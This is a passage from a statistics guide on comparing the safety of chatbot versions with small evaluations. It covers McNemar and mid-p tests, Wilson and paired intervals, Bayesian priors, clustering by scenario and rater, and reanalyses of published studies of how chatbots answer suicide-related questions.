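| 6 | 12 | 3 | 6.2 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 18 | 9 | 8.4 | 0.087 |

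A developer who publishes only "30% before, 15% after" leaves readers unable to tell strong evidence from weak.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, is too cautious. They calculated how often each version of the test would wrongly find a difference at the 5% level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. With 35 to 60 pairs, this error rate averaged 2.1% for the exact test and 3.7% for the mid-p test. Across all scenarios, the mid-p test's error rate never exceeded 5%. The ordinary large-sample test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

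An overcautious test needs more data. Across the settings that Fagerland and colleagues tried, detecting a 15-point difference with 80% power took an average of 113 pairs with the exact test and 104 with the mid-p test. They advise against using the exact test in any situation, and also against the large-sample test with a "continuity correction", which behaves similarly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected test above that, so its users always get a test that Fagerland and colleagues advise against.

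The choice between the exact and mid-p tests matters most when a result is near the significance threshold. In one of Fagerland and colleagues' examples, 2 of 21 children had overreactive airways before a stem cell transplant and 8 had them afterwards. The exact p-value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039. The plan should therefore state which test to use, and the mid-p test is a good default.

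### Why the textbook interval fails in small samples

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Miller recommends the interval for tests with many questions. With a few dozen verdicts and only a handful of failures, the distribution isn't bell-shaped, because the number of failures can't fall below zero but can rise well above its average.

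A second problem is that the standard error is estimated from the same small sample as the failure rate. If a version happens to fail less often in the sample than its true rate, both estimates are too low. The interval is then centered too low and is too narrow to include the true rate.

Suppose a version's true failure rate is 5%. On 60 prompts, it will have no failures 4.6% of the time and one failure 14.5% of the time. With no failures, the textbook 95% interval has zero width and misses the true rate. With one failure, the interval runs from −1.6% to 4.9%, so it misses the true rate and includes impossible negative rates. The interval also misses the true rate in the rare samples with far too many failures, so overall it contains the true rate only about 81% of the time.

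Statisticians call this percentage the interval's coverage. If a method has 81% coverage but people assume it has 95%, they will be overconfident about both good and bad results.

### The experiments by Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulation, so they knew the true rates. In each experiment they drew 100 sets of true values and, from each set, generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They then calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true value.

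The single-model simulations used true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. Textbook intervals contained the true rate less often than stated at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also did badly. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained the true rate about as often as stated, even in small samples.

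When the two models answered separate questions and samples were small, the textbook interval for the difference again contained the true value far less often than stated. Bowyer and colleagues also examined the odds ratio, for which the standard exact method gave intervals that were too wide. With 30 questions per model, 6.5% of them were infinitely wide, as were 1.9% with 100. Bayesian intervals performed well for both measures.

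Bowyer and colleagues' experiment on paired comparisons is the closest to the invented evaluation. They gave the two models separate true rates but made their results tend to agree from question to question. In small samples, the textbook and bootstrap intervals had much too little coverage even when they accounted for the pairing, whereas a Bayesian interval designed for paired data came close to the stated level. But the textbook interval's coverage depended on the size of the true difference, and was very similar to the Bayesian interval's when the two models were equally good.

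Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations with samples of 15 to 100. These included difficult cases, such as success rates of 2% and pairs in which nearly all the disagreements went one way. The table shows average coverage for intervals that should reach 95%:

| Prompts | One rate: textbook | One rate: Wilson | Paired difference: bootstrap | Paired difference: Bonett–Price | Paired difference: Bowyer's Bayesian method |
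|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 62.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 76.4% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 95.7% |

The failures were milder when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results. With 50 questions, coverage was 92.9% for the textbook interval and 93.5% for the paired bootstrap, so the textbook interval is not always badly wrong with a few dozen prompts. But evaluators can't tell beforehand whether it will be badly wrong for their evaluation, and the better methods take no more effort.

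### Intervals that work with a few dozen prompts

For a single unsafe rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice. It contains every rate *p* that satisfies:

|observed rate − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The textbook interval uses the observed rate inside the square root, whereas Wilson's uses the candidate rate *p*, so Wilson's interval never has zero width. For 18 unsafe responses out of 60, the Wilson interval runs from 19.9% to 42.5%, and for one out of 60, from 0.3% to 8.9%. In the earlier example, where the true rate is 5%, it has about 97% coverage.

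The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, so it guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95% and fell to 89% in the worst case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. Clopper–Pearson is preferable when a guarantee matters more than a narrow interval, such as when a developer reports an upper limit on the rate of a severe failure.

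Several methods suit a paired difference. The textbook method can produce limits outside the valid range, a weakness Newcombe (1998) addressed in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*. His method takes the Wilson interval for each version and combines their widths, allowing for the correlation between the two versions' verdicts. Tango's method resembles Wilson's. It tests each possible difference using the standard error that would apply if that difference were true, and keeps the differences that the test doesn't reject. The Bonett–Price method adds one imaginary discordant prompt in each direction and then applies the textbook formula. It is easy to calculate by hand for 13 and 4 discordant prompts out of 62.

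For the invented evaluation, the methods nearly agree:

| Method | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Textbook, paired | −27.1 to −2.9 |
| Newcombe | −27.1 to −2.7 |
| Tango | −28.0 to −2.6 |
| Bonett–Price | −27.0 to −2.0 |

All four intervals lie entirely below zero. If the prompts were independent, the intervals would support the claim that the new version is safer, though the improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points.

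The methods agree less when there are few discordant prompts. If there were only four, all favouring the new version, the estimated difference would be −6.7 points. The textbook interval would run from −13.0 to −0.4, which would appear to show an improvement. The Bonett–Price interval would run from −14.0 to +1.1, and the mid-p value would be 0.06. Tango's interval would just exclude zero, so even the better methods can disagree in a borderline case.

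Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, reviewed earlier simulation studies and found that they recommended different confidence interval methods. Several favoured Tango's or Newcombe's method in small samples, and one included the textbook method among its recommendations. Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because its coverage never fell below 90% in the settings tested. Newcombe's and Tango's intervals are both reasonable defaults for comparing two versions, and both have an advantage over Bonett–Price when failures are very rare. Evaluators can calculate intervals for paired proportions with the R package ratesci, as described in *Paired contrasts*.

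### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the evaluation, and updates it with the data. It can then give quantities that a confidence interval can't, such as the probability that the new version is safer.

One simple model for the invented evaluation starts with a prior that treats every possible division of prompts among the four outcomes (both unsafe, only old unsafe, only new unsafe, both safe) as equally plausible. After the 60 prompts, the 95% interval for the difference is about −26 to −2 points, and the probability that the new version is safer is 98.9%. The remaining 1.1% is exactly half the mid-p value, which is a property of this prior and not of p-values in general.

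Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors, which treat all success rates as equally likely. In response to the usual objection that the answer depends on the prior, they argue that with flat priors the data determine the interval almost entirely. They accept that a prior favoring some rates over others could narrow the interval, but warn that it could also be arbitrary and bias the result.

A stronger objection is that they drew the true rates in their simulations from the same flat distribution that their Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees good average coverage. To address this, they repeated the experiments with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with fixed rates, while still assuming a flat prior in the analysis. For single models, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but less so with more data. Across the experiments, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally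 at least as high as the textbook interval's.

The paired experiment is a good reason to use a Bayesian interval instead of the textbook one, but it doesn't show that Bayesian intervals are better than Newcombe's or Tango's, which it didn't include. In Arawjo's simulations, Bowyer and colleagues' paired method fell to 89.0% coverage in its worst setting, compared with 91.0% for Newcombe and 91.7% for Bonett–Price. These differences are small, and all three methods are far safer than the bootstrap.

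A Bayesian analysis is most useful when a decision-maker wants a probability, or when the design is too complicated for a ready-made formula. A developer could also put results from earlier releases into the prior, but a prior that favors an improvement could help produce the improvement that the analysis reports. The plan should therefore fix the prior, and the report should show how much the result would change with a flat prior.

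### When neither version fails

The prior matters most when there are no unsafe responses, because the data then contain little information about how small the true rate is. With no unsafe responses in 60 prompts, a flat prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.8%. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the 4.8% to 3.1%.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 60 safe responses in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%, which gives the non-Bayesian upper limit of nearly 5% mentioned earlier. Higher rates are incompatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence. For *n* prompts without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 such prompts to lower the limit to 1% and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

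Published evaluations often include counts of zero. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests the advice that language models give, DeepSeek-V3 had no failures on 65 prompts in each of three categories, but the Wilson interval for each category extended to 5.6%. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which examines when models intervene to protect a user, some behaviours appeared in none of 30 responses, and the upper limit on their rate was 11.4%. All the responses came from variations on a single scenario, and the paper warns against using the intervals to draw conclusions about other scenarios.

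Two perfect scores don't show that two versions are equally safe. Suppose the old version's true rate of unsafe responses is 0.5% and the new version's is 2%. If their failures are independent, both versions will complete a 60-prompt evaluation without a failure about 22% of the time.

When neither version fails on any prompt, no prompts are discordant, so McNemar's test has no data to use. The textbook interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies certainty that the versions are identical. Newcombe's and Tango's intervals both run from −6.0 to +6.0 points, which is too wide to show non-inferiority with the 5-point margin.

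The Bonett–Price interval runs from −4.5 to +4.5 and would pass, but this test is too lenient. If the old version never failed and the new one had a true failure rate of exactly 5%, the new one would get a perfect score 4.6% of the time. A version that is worse by the full margin would therefore pass nearly twice as often as the 2.5% standard allows. Newcombe's or Tango's interval is the better choice for testing non-inferiority when failures are rare.

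### Severity scales

A safe or unsafe verdict treats a tactless response and one that encourages suicide as the same failure. Experts can grade severity instead. Suppose the panel in the invented evaluation had graded each response from 0 to 3, with these results:

| Grade | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0: safe | 42 | 51 |
| 1: mildly unsafe | 12 | 6 |
| 2: seriously unsafe | 6 | 2 |
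| 3: encourages suicide | 0 | 1 |
| Mean grade | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The mean fell by 0.18, or nearly half, but the new version gave the only response that encouraged suicide. Under the developer's rule, that response is enough to stop the release. It doesn't stand out in the mean because a grade of 3 adds only as much to the total as three mildly unsafe responses.

Evaluators can calculate a paired interval for the mean difference as they would for verdicts, using the change in grade on each prompt. Suppose the grade fell by one on 8 prompts and by two on 4, rose by one on 2 and by three on 1, and stayed the same on the other 45. The standard error is then about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from −0.37 to +0.01. The ordinary method is more reliable with graded scores than with yes-or-no verdicts. In Arawjo's simulations of paired scores on a five-point scale, a standard *t*-interval had 94%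 to 95% coverage on average, but only 74% in its worst setting. Arawjo recommends a Bayesian alternative whose coverage never fell below 87%.

A mean also assumes that the steps between grades are equally serious. Rank-based tests partly avoid this assumption by using the order of the changes instead of their exact size. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Arawjo recommends for graded scores, gives a p-value of about 0.045 here, in favour of the new version. Ranking gives the one grave failure even less weight, because a three-grade worsening counts only slightly more than a two-grade improvement.

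An ordinal model uses the order of the grades without assigning distances between them. The most common kind, the proportional odds model, estimates how much a change of version multiplies the odds of a response being at or above each grade, and assumes that the multiplier is the same for every grade. In this example, the odds of a response being at least mildly unsafe fell by 59%, and the odds of it being at least seriously unsafe fell by 53%, so one multiplier would describe both well. But the number of responses that encourage suicide rose from zero to one. A single multiplier would summarise the common failures and hide the possibility that the most severe kind had become more likely. One such response is also too few for any model to estimate that change reliably.

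Evaluators should publish the number of responses at every grade as well as the mean. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (Ahmadi, Shi and Banad, 2026) reports the full distribution of an expert's safety ratings for a tool that schedules mental health questionnaires. The mean of 3.86 out of 5 doesn't show that 8 of the 22 ratings were a 3, which meant that the response needed revision.

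## Allowing for related prompts and shared raters

In the invented evaluation, the old version alone was unsafe on twelve prompts, and ten of these came from four of the 20 scenarios. Treating all 60 prompts as independent ignores this clustering and makes the interval too narrow.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

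*ρ* = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

It is 0 if two prompts from one scenario are no more alike than two from different scenarios, and 1 if all the prompts from a scenario give the same result. When every cluster has *m* members, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With three prompts per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.

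When two versions answer the same prompts, the design effect depends on the correlation between the differences for prompts from the same scenario, where each prompt scores −1, 0 or +1. Difficulty that affects both versions equally cancels out, so the correlation reflects whether the new version has improved more on some scenarios than on others. In the invented evaluation, the correlation is 0.50, though 20 scenarios give only a rough estimate. A standard formula gives a range of about 0.25 to 0.75, which means a design effect between 1.5 and 2.5.

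### Three analyses of the invented dataset

Suppose the developer's spreadsheet has one row per rating, with the response's majority verdict copied into each row. Counting rows gives 54 unsafe out of 180 for the old version and 27 out of 180 for the new. If those rows were independent, the p-value would be about 0.0005. But each verdict appears three times, so the correlation within a response is 1, the design effect is 3, and the 180 rows carry only as much information as 60 independent ones. Using the experts' own ratings avoids the copying but still counts each response three times. The experts gave 55 unsafe ratings to the old version and 36 to the new, a difference of −10.6 points with a p-value of 0.02, again treating rows as independent.

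When each prompt is counted once, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.035. To also allow for prompts that share a scenario, the analyst adds up the differences within each scenario and treats the 20 totals as the data. The totals are −3, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 and eleven zeros, with a mean of −9/20, or −0.45.

The squares of the totals add up to 31. Subtracting 20 × 0.45² leaves 26.95, and dividing by 19 gives a variance of 1.42, so the standard deviation is 1.19. The standard error of the mean total is 1.19/√20, or 0.266. Each total covers three prompts, so the standard error of the difference is 0.266/3, or 8.9 percentage points.

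The estimate is 15/8.9, or 1.69, standard errors below zero. With 20 totals, the *t* distribution with 19 degrees of freedom applies. It gives a p-value of 0.11 and a multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96 for the 95% interval.

| Treated as independent | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 rows per version | 4.3 | −23 to −7 | below 0.001 |
| 60 prompts | 6.2 | −27 to −3 | 0.035 |
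| 20 scenarios | 8.9 | −34 to +4 | 0.11 |

An exact test can check the last row without assuming a *t* distribution. If the versions were equally safe, a scenario with a total of −3 could just as easily have had +3. Nine scenarios have nonzero totals, so there are 2⁹, or 512, equally likely patterns of signs. Ignoring signs, the nine totals add up to 15, so their sum is −9 or lower only when the positive totals add up to 3 or less. That happens in 40 patterns, and another 40 give +9 or higher, so the p-value is 80/512, or 0.16. The mid-p value is 0.11.

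The evaluation therefore doesn't show that the new version is safer on prompts of this kind. It does show non-inferiority with the developer's 5-point margin, because the upper limit of the interval is +3.6 points, but it doesn't with a 3-point margin. A sign-flipping test leads to the same conclusions. Subtracting the margin from every prompt's difference before the test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.016 at 5 points and 0.034 at 3 points, compared with a threshold of 0.025.

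This result is disappointing for a version that halved the number of unsafe verdicts. Halving is still the best single estimate, but it depends heavily on scenarios A to D, and another 20 scenarios might not include any like them.

### Clustering in real benchmarks

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes translations of each mathematics problem into ten languages.

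| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 corresponds to a design effect of about 9, so the 9,622 questions in DROP provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The small ratio for RACE-H shows that sharing a passage doesn't always matter much, so evaluators have to measure the correlation in their own data. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for reading-comprehension tests of its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

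These are standard errors for one model's score. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is equivalent to summing the differences within each scenario. On the invented dataset it gives a standard error of 8.7 points instead of 8.9, because it divides by 20 where the calculation above divides by 19. With the usual 1.96 multiplier, the interval is −32 to +2. The two methods give nearly the same result with 20 clusters but would differ noticeably with five.

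A clustered standard error is a poor estimate when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which a model found some groups of questions harder than others. In small samples, the clustered textbook interval contained the true accuracy less often than it should. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size. As in their other main experiments, the way they drew the true values favoured the Bayesian model. They also simulated one model's accuracy, not a paired difference.

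### Methods for a small number of clusters

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for clustered data like theirs. Economists have developed several, because they often study policies that vary across only a few states or schools.

The simplest correction is to use the *t* distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09 with 20 clusters, 2.26 with ten, 2.57 with six and 4.30 with three. It should be higher if some clusters are much larger than others. Bowyer and colleagues tried *t* intervals for two models that answered separate, unrelated questions. Coverage improved, but in the smallest samples the intervals were more than 100 points wide, and they dismissed the method as useless. With 20 scenarios, the *t* distribution widens the interval much less, from 17.4 to 18.6 points either side of the estimate.

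Sign flipping needs no formula for the standard error, but it can't produce a small p-value from very few clusters. With five non-zero cluster totals, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six.

The wild cluster bootstrap extends sign flipping to more complicated analyses, such as one that adjusts for the length of the conversation. The analyst fits a statistical model with the difference between versions fixed at zero and keeps the residuals, the parts of the data that the model doesn't explain. The computer then flips the signs of all the residuals in a randomly chosen set of clusters, rebuilds the data, and recalculates the *t* statistic. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a *t* statistic at least as extreme as the one from the real data. With equal clusters and nothing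 to adjust for, as in the invented evaluation, this method gives the same p-value as flipping the totals, 0.16.

An ordinary cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, is less reliable when there are few clusters. Ahmadi and colleagues had an expert compare two systems on 22 cases from eight people's histories. The expert preferred their system in 15 of 20 decisive comparisons. Treating the comparisons as independent gave an interval for this share of 53% to 89%, and resampling the eight histories gave 57% to 94%. The second range is only slightly wider, and it may still be too narrow because there are so few histories. Ahmadi and colleagues rightly present it as a description of their data, not as a confidence interval.

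A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each scenario its own true difference and estimates how much those differences vary. It works well with unequal clusters and rare failures. With few scenarios, though, the prior on that variation can affect the width of the interval.

### Models with both prompts and raters

So far each response has had a single verdict, and the analysis has ignored who gave the ratings. A mixed-effects model can use the individual ratings and allow for scenarios, prompts and experts together. In the invented evaluation, prompts are nested in scenarios, because each prompt belongs to one scenario. Experts and prompts are crossed, because every expert rates the responses to every prompt. With *N* = 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, the model is:

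log-odds of an unsafe rating = *α* + *βN* + (*s*₀ + *s*₁*N*) + (*p*₀ + *p*₁*N*) + (*r*₀ + *r*₁*N*)

Here *β* is the average effect of changing version. The random intercepts *s*₀, *p*₀ and *r*₀ allow some scenarios and prompts to be harder than others, and some experts to be stricter. The random slopes *s*₁, *p*₁ and *r*₁ allow the effect of the new version to differ between scenarios, prompts and experts. The model treats each set of terms as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much that population varies. To get a difference in percentage points, the analyst converts the log-odds for each version into probabilities, averages them, and subtracts one version's average from the other's.

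Many published analyses include the intercepts but leave out the slopes. They assume that the new version improves every prompt's log-odds by the same amount and that every expert would agree on the size of the improvement. Their standard errors keep shrinking as ratings accumulate, even if the ratings all concern the same few prompts.

Dale Barr and colleagues argued in 2013 that researchers should include every slope their design allows, because leaving them out produces too many false positives. Hannes Matuschek and colleagues replied in 2017 that including them all can greatly reduce power when the data can't support so many terms. For a safety comparison, the scenario and expert slopes are hard to justify leaving out, since they describe how far the result would extend to other situations and experts. Adding up differences within scenarios accounts for scenario slopes automatically.

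### The RAND studies of suicide questions

The effect of leaving out slopes is easiest to see when a study has many responses to few prompts. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere published a study of how chatbots respond to 30 questions about suicide. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for 9,000 responses in all. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*.

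*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in which thirteen clinicians judged how risky it would be to answer each question directly, and two members of the research team coded every response as direct or not. A direct answer isn't always unsafe, because some of the questions ask where to find help.

No chatbot gave a direct answer to any question in the highest risk category. Each chatbot gave 600 responses without a failure, so if the responses were independent, its true failure rate would be below 0.5%. But those responses came from only six questions. If the six are a sample of the dangerous questions people might ask, a chatbot could still readily answer up to 39% of such questions.

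Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, call the study the most methodologically robust evidence to date and report its regression results. Claude's odds of answering directly were 2.01 times ChatGPT's, with an interval from 1.71 to 2.37. The chatbots were not significantly more or less likely to answer low-, medium- or high-risk questions directly than very-low-risk ones. Comparing risk levels means comparing different questions, and repeating each question 100 times can't make up for having only a few questions at each level. The narrow interval for Claude suggests that the regression had an intercept for each question but assumed the same gap between chatbots on all 30 questions.

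The follow-up study certainly used such a model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models the same 30 questions. They asked each model every question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that outside developers use. This time an automated judge classified the 30,000 responses, and it agreed with human coders on 289 of a sample of 300. The regression had a random intercept for each question and no random slopes.

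Cantor and colleagues also published the rate of direct answers for each question, so readers can calculate an interval that allows the gap between API and app to vary from question to question. The last column below does this by treating each question's gap as one observation and using the *t* distribution with 29 degrees of freedom. A positive number means more direct answers through the API.

| Model | Published difference and 95% interval (points) | Difference and 95% interval from the 30 question-level gaps (points) |
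|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.6 (2.1 to 5.1) | 4.2 (−3.2 to 11.6) |
| Claude | 15.2 (10.3 to 20.1) | 18.7 (4.4 to 33.0) |
| Gemini | −4.6 (−6.9 to −2.3) | −5.7 (−13.3 to 2.0) |
| Grok | 28.7 (21.0 to 36.4) | 34.5 (18.3 to 50.6) |
| Llama | 20.1 (15.0 to 25.2) | 24.5 (10.2 to 38.7) |

The published p-value is below 0.001 for all five models. Allowing the gap to vary makes every interval wider, and those for ChatGPT and Gemini now include zero. ChatGPT gave direct answers more often through the API on seven questions, less often on eight, and equally often on 15. One question, on which the rates were 100% and 18%, accounts for 82 of the net 126 extra direct answers. The other three models still provide good support for Cantor and colleagues' main conclusion that an app's safety may not carry over to the API.

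For ChatGPT's consumer app, the design effect is about 77, so the 3,000 responses estimate its rate on questions of this kind only as precisely as 39 independent responses would. The equivalent number may be even lower, because several of the 30 questions differ only in the method of suicide they mention.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reused the questions to compare GPT-5 models with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. They used chi-squared tests, which assume independent responses. In the highest risk category, GPT-5.1 answered directly 13.7% of the time, and the p-value against Ash was below 0.001. The researchers acknowledge that this result came from one question, which GPT-5.1 answered directly 81% of the time. A clear difference on one question out of six is weak evidence about the category. Across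 all 30 questions the gap was much larger, 68% against 11% for Ash, so Ash's overall tendency to answer less directly doesn't depend on that question.

### When there are only three raters

Expert slopes cause the same problem as question slopes, and evaluations usually have even fewer experts than scenarios. The mixed model in Guo and colleagues' diabetes study had random intercepts for the six raters and for the cases, but no random slopes. Its estimate of the chatbot's advantage was 0.78 points, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.87.

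If preference for the chatbot varied across the six raters with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, that variation alone would give a standard error of 0.4/√6, or 0.16, and an interval from about 0.4 to 1.2. The interval would include zero only if the standard deviation reached about 0.75. The direction of the result is therefore fairly secure, but the published interval is probably too narrow.

With three experts, a mixed model has only three values to estimate how much experts in general vary. Software often estimates this variation as exactly zero, and the results then look as if all experts compare the versions the same way. In the invented evaluation, the share of unsafe ratings fell by 15, 10 and 6.7 points for the three experts, a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If experts' differences follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from about 2 to 26 points.

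### Radiology's reader-and-case studies

Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. To test whether a new type of scan helps doctors find tumours, researchers usually have several doctors read both the old and new types of scan for the same patients. A different group of doctors or patients might have given a different answer, so the analysis has to allow for variation in both. Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published a widely used method in 1992, and Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published another in 1995. Stephen Hillis later showed that the two methods are closely related and improved the degrees of freedom they use.

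The methods carry over to chatbots if versions take the place of scan types, experts the place of doctors, and scenarios the place of patients. With *r* experts who rate everything, the variance of the average difference is:

Variance = *c* + *u*/*r*

Here *u* is the variance of the experts' individual differences around their average, which is 4.2², or about 17.6, in the invented evaluation. *c* is the covariance between two experts' differences, which arises because both rated responses to the same scenarios. The analyst can estimate *c* by leaving out one scenario at a time and seeing how the experts' results vary together. Adding experts reduces only the second term. Unlike a scan, a chatbot's response would be different if the same version were asked again. With one response per prompt, that randomness is part of *c*.

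For a rough calculation, we can use the variance from the scenario totals, 8.9², as *c*. Adding 17.6/3 raises the standard error from 8.9 to 9.2 points and the upper limit of the interval from +3.6 to +4.1. The new version would still be non-inferior with a 5-point margin. But if the true standard deviation between experts were more than about 6 points, the upper limit would exceed +5, and ratings from only three experts are too few to rule that out. The developer should claim non-inferiority only as judged by this panel, and recruit more experts if it wants the claim to cover other experts.

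### Are the prompts a sample or a fixed list?

Statisticians and psychologists have argued for half a century about whether to treat test materials as a sample. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised researchers who compared, say, people's reactions to nouns and verbs using a short list of each. They tested whether the result would hold for other people but not for other words, and then made claims about language in general. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

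He proposed combining two *F* statistics, one calculated across people (*F*₁) and one across words (*F*₂):

min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂)

Two values of 6, each usually significant, combine to give 3, which usually isn't.

Edward Wike and James Church objected in 1976 that researchers seldom choose words at random, so a test that assumes random sampling has no firm basis. They also thought Clark's test would miss too many real effects. In 1999 Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues argued that Clark's test is often unnecessary when researchers match the words or use the same ones in every condition. Using the same prompts for both versions removes differences in difficulty, but the new version may still help with some prompts and not others, and that variation widened the intervals in the RAND data.

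The objection about random sampling also applies to expert-written prompts, but treating them as fixed limits the claim to those prompts. Anyone who extends the claim to other conversations has to rely on judgement instead of the interval.

This choice changes what the developer can conclude from the invented evaluation. If the 60 prompts are a fixed list, the only remaining uncertainty, for this panel, is how the versions would respond and be rated another time. The model writes each response separately, so it no longer matters that some prompts share a scenario. The interval from −27 to −3 is then, if anything, too wide, because it still includes some variation between prompts. The developer could say that the new version is safer on these 60 prompts, but not that it is safer with people in distress, which most readers would want to know.

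For ChatGPT in the RAND follow-up, the gap of 4.2 points has a standard error of 0.5 if the 30 questions are treated as fixed and 3.6 if they are treated as a sample. ChatGPT clearly answered those questions more directly through the API, but it is unclear whether it would do so on others. Treating prompts as fixed makes sense for a regression test, which checks that a new version no longer fails on a list of known incidents. For a general claim about safety, the prompts should be treated as a sample. The developer should state in the plan which treatment it will use, because otherwise it could choose the narrower interval after seeing the results.

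## Reading overlapping intervals and non-significant differences

Reports on AI models often show each version's score with its own error bar and leave readers to compare the bars by eye. There can be a real difference between two versions even when their bars overlap, and separate bars don't guarantee one. Many readers assume otherwise, and the invented dataset has an example of each mistake.

### Why intervals can overlap when the difference is significant

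Suppose two versions' unsafe rates have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. Each textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its rate, so the intervals are separate only if the rates differ by more than:

1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

If the versions answered different prompts, the difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds:

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Two rates always have to be further apart for their 95% confidence intervals to separate than for their difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the rates have equal standard errors, they must differ by 3.92 standard errors for the intervals to separate, but by only 2.77 for significance. Intervals that just touch therefore give a p-value of about 0.006, not 0.05.

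*Overlapping Confidence Intervals and Statistical (In)Significance* (Yasenov, 2022) repeats an example with rates of 56% and 44%. The separate intervals, 49% to 63% and 37% to 51%, overlap, but the interval for the difference, 2 to 22 points, excludes zero.

In *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, Schenker and Gentleman (2001) showed that checking whether two confidence intervals overlap misses real differences more often than a standard test does. When the standard errors are equal, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a given difference under the standard test has only about a 51% chance if the evaluators require that the intervals not overlap. Schenker and Gentleman advise against using overlap as a formal test unless the analyst knows its weaknesses and lacks the information for a better method.

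Pairing makes the problem worse. When both versions answer the same prompts, a positive correlation between their verdicts makes the standard error of the difference smaller, but the separate intervals stay the same length. With equal standard errors, the effect is:

| Correlation | Distance between rates needed for significance (standard errors) | p-value when 95% intervals just touch |
|---|---|---|
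| 0 | 2.8 | 0.006 |
| 0.34, as in the invented evaluation | 2.3 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0001 |

Touching intervals correspond to p = 0.05 only if the correlation is −1, that is, if each version failed exactly where the other succeeded.

### Rules for comparing intervals by eye

For independent samples, the amount of overlap gives a rough p-value. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, measures it against the length of one arm, the distance from the estimate to one end of its interval:

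| Two independent 95% intervals | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|
| Overlap by a whole arm | 0.2 |
| Overlap by half an arm | 0.05 |
| Just touch | 0.01 |
| Have a gap of half an arm | 0.001 |

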